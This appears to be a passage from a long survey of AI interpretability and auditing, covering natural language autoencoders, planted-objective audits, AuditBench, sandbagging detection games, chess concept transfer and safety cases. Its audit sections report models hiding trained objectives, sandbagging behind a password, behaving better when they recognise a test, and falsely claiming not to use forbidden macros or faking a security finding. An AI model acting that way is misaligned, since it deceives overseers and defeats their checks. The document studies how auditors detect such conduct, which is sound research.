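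So the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. That can't have been the only reason, because the model still refused to blackmail anyone in 167 runs, usually on ethical grounds. An auditor who had read only the original 180 answers would have concluded that the model never attempts blackmail in this situation.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the model under investigation had learned to get users to guess the word "tree" without ever saying it, and the oracle revealed both the aim and the word. Such results are hard to interpret because, as *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and work from that, giving an answer anyone could get by reading that text. A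 question can also suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to ten per cent.

Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), involves no questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes it as an autoencoder in which an English description replaces the dictionary of features. It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives an activation *h* in place of a word and writes a description *z*. A reconstructor sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Both first practise on summaries of ordinary text, since without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. The measure of success is

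1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 is perfect. The practice stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4 and the full training 0.6 to 0.8.

The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true. The two parts could develop a private code, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning. But the descriptions often contain made-up claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely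 to be true. These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can look up, so they can't show how often a description is wrong about the model's own processing.

The researchers edited the descriptions to test whether the model's output would change. In one test, Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about someone who grabs a carrot, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from both the original and the edited description, and added the difference to the model's real activation. In about half the attempts, the poem no longer ended with a rabbit, and "mouse" and "house" were the most common endings. A second test is more convincing, because the edit did not name the new output. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even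 ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test with a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers asked it to identify attributes of a text that it might not report correctly, such as the native language of the writer of an English essay. Under almost all of 32 phrasings of the request, the model did better when given descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations therefore held information that the model did not report when asked directly about the text.

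### A model with a planted objective

In an alignment audit, auditors have to find an unwanted aim that nobody has described in advance. To test whether they can do this, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind audit in March 2025. They had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

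Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. This shows that a skilled team can uncover a concealed objective, but four attempts are too few to measure how much each tool contributed, and the same people cannot try again once they know the answer.

Anthropic's researchers therefore built AI agents that can repeat the audit many times from the same starting point. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts under realistic conditions. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate was 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to success. The researchers also used this audit while developing the agents, so the rates may not carry over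 to other models.

The contribution of the interpretability tools was also less clear than it seemed. The agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional study, but failed with one trained on other text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the SAE had been an indirect way to search for incriminating documents. They repeated the audit with a newer agent and with an SAE and an NLA both trained on generic text.

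Agents with the NLA found the root cause without access to the training data, while the SAE didn't reliably help in any condition. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the descriptions of the activations and found a reference to known biases of reward models. The NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of these biases, and training it to describe activations seems to have enabled it to express that knowledge. This would also work in a real audit, since a developer has the weights. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an NLA made for one model works almost as well on versions of that model with light further training, so a developer may not need a new one for every version.

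Some details make this success less impressive. The output of an NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor who had picked that layer could have missed the explanation. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which may be fair but favours their method. When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional study, they often found the study almost immediately, and the NLA did not improve their results.

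The Jacobian lens also detected this objective. When Gurnee and colleagues applied it at the start of the model's answers, including answers to prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 words. They never appeared for a normal model, and the logit lens showed neither word. The researchers knew which words to count, but an auditor would have had to notice them in a list made up mostly of words like "assistant" and "chat".

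### Comparing tools on many planted behaviours

AuditBench uses 56 models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a Llama model to have one of 14 behaviours in each version, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russian interests and a habit of inventing citations. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing. An agent then had ten guesses to identify the behaviour. It could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool.

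| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of an answer, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. They prompt the model outside its usual role, where its training not to confess has less effect. They worked only when another model generated many varied prompts for them. Agents that had to use the same techniques on their own did no better than agents without them, and they never tried text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

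White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did harm because it made models confess, as intended, but often to faults they didn't have, and the agents followed these false leads.

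An agent may also fail to use a good clue. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The SAE came close to revealing this, with features about the input and output format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Failure to use good information also reduced the benefit of explanations in the invented hospital. Tools did better on some behaviours than on average. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, agents succeeded once in 16 attempts without an extra tool, 8 times with the SAE and 14 times with an activation oracle, but 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

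*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) gives one reason why questioning a model can reveal more than examining its activations. A model that refuses a direct question about its secret may not need to recall the secret in order to refuse, in which case the activations would not contain it. Supplying the first words of the answer and having the model continue from them worked very well.

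Black-box methods did badly in a different contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. It tested whether a team could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three normal models.

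The prompts failed because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a real, weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural. A probe correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but it also reacted to models that weren't sandbagging and that the first team had trained to use odd language such as double negatives, so the investigators did not know which signals to believe. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two out of five right. Training on one correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, but it sometimes improved other models as well. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging, although it doesn't reliably detect it.

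These contests don't show that interpretability tools generally beat plain questioning. Good black-box tools did better on AuditBench, and searching the training data was hard to beat when the data contained the answer. White-box tools were most useful when the model imitated innocent behaviour well or the auditor had no incriminating data to search. All these results come from planted behaviours, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops gradually in ordinary training.

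### Audits before release

Anthropic has used these methods on models before releasing them, mainly to explain behaviour that auditors had already noticed. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker from early in the text. In one case this began before the word "vodka" appeared, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The auditors guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and then found such examples in the data.

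The methods have also revealed things that the models' text left out. In training, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a program although the task forbade them, and added a line claiming that it had used none. The NLA descriptions presented the line as a trick to mislead a grader. During a failed search for a security flaw, Opus 4.6 decided to insert a false one and report it as a discovery. The Jacobian lens showed "fake" when Opus 4.6 wrote "add", before the model's text mentioned any deception.

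Such words need careful reading. In a case like the rigged calculation, the lens showed "hiding" before the wrong result had arrived. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, rather than to a plan to conceal the result.

A third use is to check the audit itself, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition at 50 random tokens per transcript. They found them in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests, and took this 4 per cent as the false alarm rate. Signs appeared in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations they examined. On seven of these 10, the model never wrote that it was being tested. More realistic test prompts usually reduced this share. The figures are useful for comparing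 evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model expected a test. On the blackmail scenario, the method found fewer signs than appeared in the model's own text.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit procedure on models with known faults. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. Nobody had trained the three models to hide their sabotage, so this tested the easiest case.

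Gurnee and colleagues also applied their findings by training a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new words' directions from its activations undid most of the improvement. This result supports their claim that the representations a model can put into words also guide its silent reasoning. But the technique may carry the same risk as training on a chain of thought. If developers train a model until the lens shows "honest", they have weaker grounds for treating that word as independent evidence of honesty.

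### The dispute over internal explanations

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in 2025 that this research is urgent because AI systems are gaining power faster than people are learning to understand them. The evaluations give his argument some support. If a model can recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, as happened in the blackmail experiment, better tests of behaviour alone may not reveal what it would do elsewhere.

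Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object that the field has produced little after years of effort. They argue that a large network is a complex system, like the weather, and that people should not expect to reduce it to a few mechanisms they can follow. They would rather study larger patterns in its activations. The Google DeepMind results fit this objection, since a single direction found with labelled examples outperformed an elaborate attempt to list the model's concepts. But the objection applies most strongly to complete accounts of a network. Smith and colleagues themselves argue that an imperfect approximation may be enough to debug a failure or detect deception. For example, the auditors traced the Russian answers to faulty data without understanding most of the network.

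Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues that a list of a model's features cannot prove that a danger is absent. Suppose an auditor lists a million features and none is labelled "deception". The list may be incomplete, as it probably was in the Google DeepMind study, or a label may be wrong. A dangerous plan may also combine features that are harmless separately, such as knowledge of a password and an interest in finishing a task. Gurnee and colleagues accept a similar limit for their lens. A model can still speak fluently and do much of its routine processing when the representations that the lens reads are suppressed, so the lens might not show a well-practised bad habit.

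Defenders can reply that no other method proves absence either. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the Google DeepMind study, takes roughly this position and regards interpretability as one layer of protection among several, not a guarantee. How much an extra layer adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If questioning misses 40 of 100 dangerous models and white-box tools miss 50, the two together miss 20 if their failures are independent, but still 40 if the white-box tools miss every model that questioning misses.

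AuditBench gives some reason to fear the worse case. The models that had learned their behaviour from examples and had the stronger training against confessing it were the hardest to audit by any method. Agents found the behaviour in these models in 22.2 per cent of attempts on average, and no tool, white-box or black-box, improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which of their models most resemble a future system with a fault that nobody trained into it deliberately, so they advise testing every tool on many kinds of model.

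## Explaining the domain: what a model has learned about the world

A scientist can examine a model to learn about the subject it was trained on, whereas the auditors in these contests wanted to learn about the model itself. She might train a network to predict which leukaemia patients will respond to a drug, then examine the network to learn which genes affect the response. Her conclusion is a domain explanation, which here means a claim about patients, and it can be wrong even if she has described the network perfectly.

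### From the model to the world

To conclude that gene X matters in patients from the fact that a model uses it, a researcher needs an accurate model, a faithful explanation and evidence about causes.

A scientist has to check a model's accuracy against data, because a false model can be as easy to understand as a true one. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) illustrate this in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* with Newton's law of gravity. The law is as easy to read with the gravitational constant set to 1 as with its measured value, although in the usual units a value of 1 would make gravity about 15 billion times too strong. They therefore treat understanding a model's structure and relating it to scientific knowledge as separate steps. Physicists often manage only the first. For example, they can display the patterns that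 a layer of an image network responds to without matching those patterns to any physical quantity. A discovery requires both steps, and Gambhir and colleagues describe a result without the second as "just a contextless list of numbers, fits, and measurements".

If an explanation is unfaithful, the model's accuracy doesn't support the explanation's claim about the world. For example, a surrogate might point to gene X when the network relied on gene Y. The network's accuracy would then be evidence only about Y.

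Even a faithful explanation of an accurate model does not establish what causes an outcome, as the asthma example showed. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats a mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the domain, because the model may reach its answers through a different process from the one that produced the data. Researchers should derive precise predictions from the hypothesis and test them with new data or experiments, where possible without using the model. For the leukaemia drug, a laboratory could switch off gene X in cancer cells and test whether the drug still works.

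### True to the model or true to the data

Feature attributions can describe either the model or the data, and the two aims can give different numbers for the same patient. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, traced the difference to how a program fills in the hidden features when it calculates Shapley values. It can use either of these definitions of the output when only the features in *S* are known:

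observational: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The observational version averages the model's output over patients who share this patient's known values. The interventional version sets the known features to this patient's values and fills in the rest from patients in general, ignoring any connection between the known features and the rest. SHAP's original definition is observational, but its usual shortcut of treating features as independent makes it interventional in practice.

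Suppose two blood tests, A and B, tend to rise together. Each result is expressed as a number of standard deviations above average, and the correlation is 0.8, so patients whose B is 2 have an average A of 1.6. The model uses only A:

risk in per cent = 10 + 5·A

A patient has a result of 2 on both tests, so her estimated risk is 20 per cent, 10 points above average. The two definitions divide those 10 points as follows:

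| Known results | Interventional output | Observational output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 20 | 20 |
| B only | 10 | 18 |
| Both | 20 | 20 |
| **Attribution to A** | 10 | 6 |
| **Attribution to B** | 0 | 4 |

The 18 comes from expecting A to be about 1.6 when B is 2. Revealing B therefore adds 8 points if it comes first and none if it comes second, for an average of 4.

The zero is true to the model, since editing B in the patient's record would never change her score, while the 4 is true to the data, since B carries much of the same information as A. Neither number measures the effect of treatment, because "interventional" refers to changing the model's inputs, not to treating the patient. If B causes the damage and A only rises with it, a drug that lowered only A to its average would cut the estimated risk to 10 per cent but leave the patient as ill as before.

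Chen and colleagues saw the same split in a survey of 25,535 Americans. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. Interventional attributions gave body mass index no credit, while observational ones gave it some credit and reduced the credit given to the other features. An auditor can use observational attributions to detect a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature the developer removed, although Chen and colleagues note that a plain correlation analysis can also find features that stand in for the removed one.

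They then tried both versions on a task where the model itself matters. They trained a model on loans from the company LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default, and simulated applicants trying to lower their predicted risk. Each applicant changed up to ten features to their average values, in order of their attribution ranking. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This is good evidence about which features move the score, but the simulation did not test whether the changes would make anyone more likely to repay.

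Chen and colleagues studied a task where the domain matters, using measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes plus random noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 true genes than the interventional one, and both beat a random order, which would contain about four true genes per hundred. The Lasso may pick the wrong gene from a group, but the observational ranking spreads credit across the group, which brings the right gene back onto the list.

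Spreading credit among correlated genes also adds genes that only accompany the right one, so the list is a set of candidates for the laboratory. A biologist studying a real drug has no list of 40 true genes to compare it with. Chen and colleagues found that an Elastic Net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated genes, does much of this spreading by itself, without a special choice of attribution. They conclude that most uses of explainable AI call for attributions that are true to the model, because the purpose is to explain that model. A hospital that wants to know why its risk score is high needs these, while a researcher choosing which genes to test next may prefer attributions that spread credit.

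### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Chess is a convenient domain for learning from a model, because people have studied it for centuries and strong programs can evaluate a move quickly. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became better than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from its network, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games.

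Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a direction in the network's activations, and searched for useful ones in these steps:

1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in training.
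2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered, and looked for a direction that separated them.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the direction. They kept the direction only if this student, which had agreed with the full program on fewer than 20 per cent of such positions, improved on new ones.
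4. They kept only directions that activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct better than activations from human games could.

The second step solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every move *t*

where *v* is the direction, z⁺ₜ is the activation along the preferred line and z⁻ₜ is the activation along a worse one. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in *v*, keeps the concept simple. (The inequality needs a margin, because *v* = 0 would otherwise satisfy it.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality points the other way.

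The third step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and the fourth removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. The students learned much more from positions that illustrated a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, so the selected positions taught them something more specific than stronger play in general.

Schut and colleagues then taught 13 of these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then solved new puzzles. Nobody named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

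| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The grandmasters improved on eight concepts, showed no change on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but the published counts imply at least 0.3 if each of the 13 concepts is treated as one observation. The improvement is still probably real, but the estimate is much less precise than reported.

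Its cause is less certain. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and acknowledge that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. They also note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied other surprising positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped to settle this, but the study made such a comparison only for the student networks.

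In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly pointless detour weakened the cover around Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. White could later give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six, and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

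*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a similar test for scientific discoveries by AI. The strongest evidence would be that scientists taught by the system can solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. It is harder to pass this test with a plausible story than to satisfy a request for an explanation that way. The paper also warns that a fluent account of a discovery may be a post-hoc rationalisation, and recommends linking the explanation to the evidence or experiment that produced the conclusion.

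The chess study meets much of this standard, because the grandmasters had to solve new puzzles. But the lessons and the answers both came from AlphaZero, so the puzzles measured whether people had learned to match its choices. This is a minor weakness in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is well established, but it would be serious with a medical model. Doctors could learn from the pneumonia model to predict low risk for asthmatic patients, and would then score well on new cases from the same hospitals.

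The grandmasters also learned from examples, so nobody had to put the concepts into words. Schut and colleagues later tried to describe some of them, but warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. A player can use a concept in a game without stating it, but a regulator can't compare a concept with medical evidence until somebody has stated it as a claim.

### Checking a model against accepted knowledge

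Experts can use a domain explanation to check the model as well as to learn from it. In the medical papers that Holmberg and colleagues reviewed, a central aim was to match a network's internal representations with concepts that doctors use, so that people would trust its decisions. In one of these papers, a network had representations that corresponded to concepts dermatologists routinely use.

When a model's findings conflict with accepted knowledge, the conflict points to a hazard or a discovery. In Chen and colleagues' model of deaths, higher blood pressure and a larger waist lower the predicted risk, although doctors usually consider both bad signs. People with high blood pressure may be receiving treatment that lowers their risk, as the asthmatic pneumonia patients were. Serious illness can also make people thin, or risk may rise at both low and high values, which a linear model can't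 represent. The coefficients don't show which explanation is right, and a hospital should not stop treating high blood pressure because of them.

In a hypothetical example, experts check 1,000 models against accepted knowledge, and 100 of the models have a dangerous fault. The experts find a conflict in 20 of the faulty models and in 45 of the 900 sound ones.

| | Faulty | Sound | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
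| Conflict found | 20 | 45 | 31% |
| No conflict found | 80 | 855 | 9% |

Finding a conflict raises the chance that a model is faulty from 10 to 31 per cent, so a conflict is worth investigating, though most conflicts come from sound models. Finding no conflict lowers the chance of a fault only from 10 to about 9 per cent. These figures depend on how often faulty models pass the check, and there are good reasons to expect that many would.

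Experts look for concepts they already know. AlphaZero's network contained many of these, but also plans that world champions missed. Someone who examined it only for familiar ideas could have concluded that it represents chess as people do.

The model and the experts may have learned the same mistake. If doctors wrongly believe that a symptom is harmless, they may not order the tests that would reveal the illness, and the records will seem to confirm the belief. A model trained on those records will reproduce their mistake.

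A model can also understand its domain correctly and still behave harmfully, so an expert who checks only its knowledge won't learn how it uses that knowledge. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed accurate knowledge of computer security. A model that represents drug interactions correctly can use that knowledge to avoid a dangerous prescription or to write one.

AlphaZero's queen sacrifice shows why a conflict isn't proof of a fault either. The rule against trading a queen for a knight and a bishop is good advice in most positions, but AlphaZero's plan works because of a detail that the rule ignores. A player can test the plan by analysing the position with another program. Testing the asthma effect by sending patients home could kill them, so a hospital can instead look at treatment records or trial results, and keep the patients in hospital until the question is settled. This caution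 will sometimes delay the use of a real discovery, but in medicine the delay usually does less harm than acting on a shortcut.

### Microscope AI

If people can extract what a model has learned, they may not need to let it act. This is the idea behind microscope AI, a safety proposal associated with the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post from 2019 that Olah called a fairly accurate account of his views. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do.) Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) reduces the proposal to two steps:

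1. Train a model to predict some body of data, and use interpretability tools to verify that the model isn't performing any optimisation, which here means searching for ways to achieve an aim.
2. Use the tools to find out what the model has learned about the data, and let people use that knowledge to make decisions.

A microscope AI would let people study what a model has learned, whereas an agent takes actions and an oracle gives useful answers. In Olah's example, Google Translate, an oracle gives people translations, while a microscope would give them the knowledge of languages that the system learned in order to translate. Because people would rely on what they found inside the model and not on its output, a model with a harmful goal would have fewer ways to pursue it.

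*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that some ways of learning about a domain by studying a trained model are already possible. Neural networks can handle very large collections of mixed data, such as images with text. Older methods of finding patterns can't, and they usually assume linear relationships. Most scientists can't yet use the approach because it takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the subject itself, and few people have all three. AlphaZero is a partial example. Schut and colleagues used it as a microscope by studying its activations, but it had learned by acting, and it still chose the moves that served as lessons.

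The proposal could replace agents only if extraction were fairly complete. The chess method finds only concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, and keeps only those that a weaker network can learn. It was not meant to recover everything AlphaZero knows. The verification in the first step is harder still, because it requires showing that something is absent. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), credibly claiming that a model contains no dangerous mechanism is a largely unsolved problem, even for models that anyone can inspect.

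Olah was more optimistic about extraction than many safety researchers. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that with enough effort people could translate a network into readable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel. He expected models' concepts to become clearer as the models improved, up to roughly human ability, and then to become increasingly alien. The grandmasters' results fit this fairly well. People could learn some superhuman concepts, but the learners were world champions who studied for many hours, and they made no progress on five of the 13. Hubinger suggests that people could use AI systems to help them understand more alien models, but they would then have to trust those systems.

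Competition is a more immediate obstacle. After their lessons, the grandmasters still missed AlphaZero's move in 27 of 51 puzzles, while anyone who let AlphaZero play would have found all 51. The researchers chose difficult positions, so the gap in an ordinary game would be smaller, but each lesson also took time that AlphaZero didn't need. A company that insists on learning from its model before acting will often lose to one that lets its model act. Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive, and placed more hope in using interpretability to audit models. Hubinger saw one possible exception. If the leading group of developers had a large lead and very good tools, it might be able to rely on microscopes for long enough to work out how to make agents safe.

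The proposal also leaves people free to misuse what they learn. Suppose a company trains a model to predict which molecules are poisonous, to exclude them from drug development. If researchers extract the chemical principle that makes a molecule deadly, poisoners can use it too. The company can restrict access to the model or train it to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't withdraw a principle that people have already learned. Honest users can also do harm if the extracted principle is really a shortcut, because every hospital that adopts it will make the same mistake. Keeping the model from acting prevents neither kind of harm, so people would have to test each finding and decide who may see it before publishing it.

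## Explanations as evidence in safety approval and law

Regulators also have to test claims about a model, and developers may offer explanations as evidence. In medicine, aviation and other hazardous fields, developers often present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result. When that evidence includes an explanation, the reviewer has to work out which claim it supports, what further evidence it needs and how much of the argument would still hold without it.

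### A safety case for the ventilator model

Jia and colleagues wrote a partial safety case for their convolutional network, which predicts when a patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The main claim is that its predictions are timely. Explanations support three of the narrower claims:

| Claim | Explanation | Further evidence needed | What remains without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients were suitable | Which training patients most affected one prediction | Error rates on many patients | Two networks with similar accuracy |
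| The network is robust | Changes that would reverse one patient's prediction | Proof that smaller changes would not reverse it, for many patients | Nothing |
| The network relies on medically sensible signs | Ranking of features | Medical literature, clinicians' review, a test of faithfulness | Medical knowledge with no link to the network |

The first claim concerns patients who needed the breathing tube back within 48 hours of its removal. Jia and colleagues suspected that these patients taught the network to recommend removal too early. They trained one network with them and one without, and picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them was right that this patient should stay on the ventilator. They then estimated how each training patient *z* had affected the other network's error on the test patient *t*:

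influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, ∇L is how the error changes with the network's weights, and H is a matrix of how those changes vary. A positive result means that giving *z* more weight in training would increase the error on *t*. Three of the 15 most harmful training patients had needed the tube back, so Jia and colleagues left the whole group out.

This is a plausible cause of one error, but it isn't evidence that the chosen network is safer overall. The excluded patients are those for whom removing the tube went badly, so a reviewer should ask how often each network recommends removal too early on a test set that includes such patients.

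To assess robustness, Jia and colleagues used the record of a 78-year-old woman. The network gave her a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. A program searched for similar records with scores below 0.5 and produced three, which differed from hers in at least five features. Jia and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is robust for this patient, but accept that one patient is not enough.

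However, a record with five changes proves only that five can reverse the prediction, and four might be enough. All three altered records include a successful trial of breathing without help, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode, so a reviewer could begin by changing these one at a time. Two of the records also look impossible, because they report a successful breathing trial for a patient whose rate of unassisted breaths is still zero.

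The feature ranking has better support, since clinicians and the medical literature agree that the top five features matter. Jia and colleagues prefer rankings to if-then rules because clinicians agree more easily on which factors are important than on exact rules. Their reasons for choosing DeepLIFT, the method behind the ranking, concern its general mathematical properties rather than its faithfulness to this network. A reviewer could test that faithfulness by changing high-ranked and low-ranked features and comparing the effects on the output.

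If a reviewer rejected all three explanations, the safety case would still contain good evidence that the network separates ready from unready patients in old records, but none that it is robust or has a sensible medical basis. The safety case depends this much on the explanations partly because other evidence is missing. Jia and colleagues leave the claims about data quality and correct software undeveloped, and they say that approval will often require clinical trials. A trial showing that patients came off the ventilator at the right time would support the main claim more directly than any ranking.

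Jia and colleagues also draw safety as a hexagon whose corners stand for performance, data management, the user interface, robustness, explainability and other safeguards. They suggest that its area could eventually help to compare systems. But a large area could hide a fatal weakness. A system with full marks on five corners and zero for robustness would still have two-thirds of the full area, although good explanations can't compensate for a system that fails when a sensor reading changes slightly.

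### Whether the reader can use the explanation

A safety case that relies on people reading explanations also needs evidence about those people. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) presents a reusable argument. A developer using it has to show that the method explains the right thing faithfully, that the explanation reaches the right people when and where they need it, and that they can understand its format.

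Ward and Habli's example is a DeepMind system for diagnosing eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another uses the map to recommend a diagnosis and a referral. Eye doctors work in the same order. Ward and Habli argue that the map is faithful by definition, because it is a step in the calculation and not a description produced afterwards.

The tissue map has a considerable advantage over a heatmap because a doctor can compare it with the scan. If the map is wrong, she knows that the diagnosis rests on a mistake. But the second network could still produce a wrong diagnosis from a correct map, and the doctor couldn't see why. The argument that doctors will understand the system also rests on its resemblance to their usual work, and it includes no evidence that they notice wrong maps. A developer could test this by including some faulty maps in a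 trial and counting how many the doctors catch.

Ward and Habli warn that even highly faithful explanations can mislead. Several different explanations may fit a model equally well, a small change in the input may produce a very different explanation, and none of them necessarily reflects cause and effect. They did not evaluate their own pattern with practitioners, leaving that to future work.

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, discussed similar problems with clinicians, developers and other experts at a workshop in March 2025. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* records a view that model explanations suit regulators, while decision explanations suit clinicians. Participants wanted developers to test explanation tools carefully with users. They also heard that such tools often add another layer to interpret, which can increase the risk of human error. (The document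 is a summary of the discussion, not formal policy.)

One system they examined, OncoFlow, has a checkable step like the tissue map. One model extracts facts from a cancer patient's records, and another matches them to possible treatments. A doctor can compare the extracted facts with the records, but this won't reveal what the records lack, such as the patient's preferences. Participants therefore wanted such systems to show which information was missing.

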